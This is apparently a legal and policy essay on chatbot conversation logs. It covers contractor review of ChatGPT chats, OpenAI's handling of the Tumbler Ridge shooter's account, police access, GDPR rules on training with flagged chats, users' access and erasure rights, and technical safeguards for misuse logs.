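On 14 September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. Their work was meant to improve the chatbot, for instance by making it less likely to flatter people, not to look for misuse. Someone who works with the prompts doubted that users knew this was happening.

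The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says the filter is a model that, by OpenAI's own description, can miss unusual identifiers. Reviewers can also see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which adds clues to the user's identity, sometimes including what they have used ChatGPT for before and roughly where they may live.

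Cox's outlet asked OpenAI where it had told users about this. The company did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. As Constantin points out, the duty to inform from *EDPS v Single Resolution Board* applies here too, so OpenAI cannot justify failing to tell users by saying that its contractors don't know whose chats they read. It is less clear whether a help page is enough, since the GDPR allows companies to give information in layers but requires it to be easy to find.

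Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who switch the setting on. In Christakis's comparison of five chatbots, every provider reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warned users about this in the chat interface.

The report shows how many people can end up reading text that OpenAI stored for its users' convenience, though it does not show that anyone there took conversations from a misuse log. A readable misuse log would be just as useful to a team that rates replies, and only the company's own rules and access controls would stop that team from using it.

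### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

Providers also give conversations to the police on their own initiative. American law has long let email and messaging companies disclose content in an emergency, and providers now apply the same framework to AI chats, which are more intimate and harder to interpret. Christakis found that the public knows almost nothing about the criteria for these referrals, their number or their error rates.

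On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local school, and then herself. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI's safety system had flagged her account for conversations about gun violence, and that the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed she was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for a referral, and argues that it had no duty to warn anyone.

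She then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

Supporters of logs can fairly point out that somebody has to be able to read a conversation to recognise a threat in it. The families also need the stored messages to find out what the chatbot told her, and OpenAI still had thousands of them in November 2026.

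OpenAI's classifier worked, and if the plaintiffs are right, so did its reviewers, so keeping everyone else's chats for another month would not have changed the decision in June 2025 not to call the police. To recognise the shooter when she came back, OpenAI needed something that linked her two accounts, such as a device identifier or a phone number, and it could have kept that for banned users alone. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company has since promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders and to set up procedures for referring threats to the police. Neither promise requires keeping ordinary users' conversations for longer.

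A lower threshold for referrals also risks sending police to the homes of people who have done nothing wrong, such as a woman who asks a chatbot about poisons because she is writing a novel. Christakis lists an armed police call-out in Strasbourg alongside Tumbler Ridge as an example of what is at stake.

In the EU, a company may not create a log to fight crime, but it may, and sometimes must, report what it finds while enforcing its own rules. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they become aware of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. If it does, a provider that reads more conversations will have to report more of them.

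Police can also seek stored logs from the provider. Christakis describes "reverse-prompt" warrants, which police use to identify everyone who entered a given prompt rather than to obtain one suspect's chats. The provider can comply only if it holds searchable text, and the longer it keeps that text, the more innocent people the search will turn up. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that American police should need a warrant for any chat log.

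OpenAI's privacy arguments after the Tumbler Ridge shooting also protected the company, which complicates the picture of a provider as guardian of its users' privacy. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, according to British Columbia's attorney general, OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province. The company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited provincial privacy law, but the province itself wanted the chats made public.

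The judge also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. Stanford CIS (2026), a centre for internet law, had argued in March that prompts and replies clearly fall under the Act. If other courts agree with the judge, people who want chat logs for a lawsuit will face one fewer obstacle.

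### Flagged chats as training data

A provider that wants better classifiers can train them on conversations it has already flagged. Anthropic's consumer terms of autumn 2025 allowed it to train on chats flagged for safety review even if the user had opted out of training. The permitted purposes were detecting harmful content, enforcing its policies and advancing its safety research.

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what a controller must consider when it wants to use data for a new purpose without consent or a law that permits it. If a provider wants to train a model on stored logs, the result of this assessment depends heavily on the kind of model.

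| Factor in Article 6(4) | Training a misuse classifier | Training the next chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both serve to detect misuse | Loose |
| Context and relationship with the user | Users may expect a provider to learn from attacks | Users who opted out expect the company to respect that |
| Nature of the data | Often about health or suspected crimes | The same |
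| Consequences | Fewer mistakes, unless wrong labels teach it to flag innocent people | The model could repeat private text to a stranger |
| Safeguards | Short, rewritten examples may be enough | The company may need much more text, and can't easily remove it from the model |

In *Digi*, the case about the forgotten test database, the CJEU required a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the old purpose and the new one, and a use that does not depart from customers' legitimate expectations. Training a phishing classifier on confirmed phishing attempts probably meets that test, but training a commercial chatbot on them probably doesn't. "Safety research" could pass or fail, because it might mean measuring how often a filter fails or teaching a new product to refuse requests politely, so the provider should specify which it means.

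A provider could avoid the compatibility test by stating both purposes when it collects the data, but it would need a legal basis for each. Either way, it would need an Article 9 exception to train on any health data in a flagged chat.

Logs used for training can also affect a model after their retention period ends. Anthropic tells consumers that a deleted chat will not be used in future training, but that it stays in models already trained and in training runs already in progress. An outsider is much less likely to recover the text from a classifier that returns only a score than from a chatbot, which is another reason to treat the two differently.

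### What users can do about a misuse log

Under Article 15, the man with the headaches can ask for a copy of his conversations and of any scores, flags and reviewers' notes that relate to him. He can also ask how long the data will be kept and who receives it. The CJEU held in *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023) that people can generally demand the names of the actual recipients, so he could find out whether his chat went to a contractor or, in principle, to the police.

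A user can also find out when and why his log was read. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his account. The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of those consultations, but normally not to the names of staff who had acted on the bank's instructions.

The GDPR lets a provider withhold some information when a user requests a copy of their data. Providing the copy must not harm other people's rights, so the provider can remove the name of a victim who reported the user. It may also protect trade secrets, such as how a classifier works, but it can't use them as a reason to withhold everything. It can refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive.

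These exceptions don't fully prevent access requests from tipping off an attacker. Suppose someone tries a different method on each of ten accounts, then requests the data on all of them. If three replies contain flags and seven do not, the attacker knows which seven methods to keep using. Article 23 allows EU or national law to restrict access where necessary to prevent or investigate crime, but a provider's usage policy can't create such a restriction, and the rules may vary between countries.

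If a provider tells only suspects that it has withheld information, they can infer that they are under investigation. Where the law permits withholding, the provider could tell everyone who requests their data that its reply may omit details of current investigations. It could also hand over the conversations, which the user wrote, and withhold the scores until its investigation ends.

Disclosure can endanger an honest user as well. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to leave a violent husband, deletes the chat, and doesn't know that a classifier flagged it. If he has her password and requests a copy of her data, he may receive the conversation she thought was gone. A provider should therefore ask for more proof of identity than a login before it sends anyone the contents of a misuse log, at least if the request looks odd.

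An erasure request is most likely to succeed once a reviewer has cleared a flag. It is unlikely to succeed during an investigation or a dispute over a ban, when the provider can rely on the exemption for legal claims. An objection under Article 21 will seldom stop automated checks, but it should have a better chance of stopping training on a conversation, since the provider can train a classifier without one person's chat. If the provider has already shared the conversation, it must tell the recipient about the erasure where feasible, but it cannot make the police or opposing lawyers return the conversation.

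### Which safeguards block which route

A provider can record every time someone opens the log, and keep the log apart from the systems that its product teams use. It can also encrypt the log with purpose-bound keys, which a key service releases only to approved programs and people for a stated purpose. For example, the service would release the key to the misuse classifier but refuse a request from the training team. The provider can also publish how many conversations it has disclosed, to whom and on what grounds.

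| Safeguard | Litigation | Human review | Police | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access records | No | Deter snooping, but not reading the company has approved | Show who sent what | Reveal bulk copying |
| Separate storage | No | Keeps product contractors out | No | Blocks routine reuse |
| Purpose-bound keys | No, if the provider can issue a key | Block unapproved readers | Block informal requests, but not valid orders | Block it until someone changes the rules |
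| Published counts | No | Only if they include reviewers | Expose a rise in referrals | No |
| Deletion | Yes, if it happens before the order | Yes | Yes, for what is gone | Yes, if it happens before training |

The first three safeguards work well against a company's own staff, because the company can enforce its rules on them. They would have stopped a misuse log from reaching Project Lily's contractors. They work less well against management, which can approve a new purpose and have the key service set to allow it. Requiring an outside auditor to agree to each new purpose would make that harder.

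Christakis recommends that providers notify users when they escalate a conversation for review, or show them a record of the kinds of access. An immediate notice would warn attackers, but a provider could wait until it has cleared the flag. He also wants users to have separate controls for safety and product improvement, so that they can agree to one without agreeing to the other.

A court order can override nearly all of these safeguards if the provider can read the data. OpenAI kept its preserved chats in a separate, locked system with audited access, but the court could still have ordered it to disclose them. Access records would have shown what OpenAI handed over but would not have prevented the disclosure. An order can also suspend automatic deletion, as the one in New York did, so a short retention period protects only data the provider erased before the order.

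Encrypting logs under keys that only the customer holds gives better protection, though a court can then order the customer to disclose them. For consumers, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode on 13 May 2026 that lets people talk to its AI without Meta being able to read the conversation. Christakis observes that a provider can hardly be forced to disclose such a chat, but also can't intervene when someone describes a plan to kill people. A provider that can read the messages may not intervene either, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI did not call the police.
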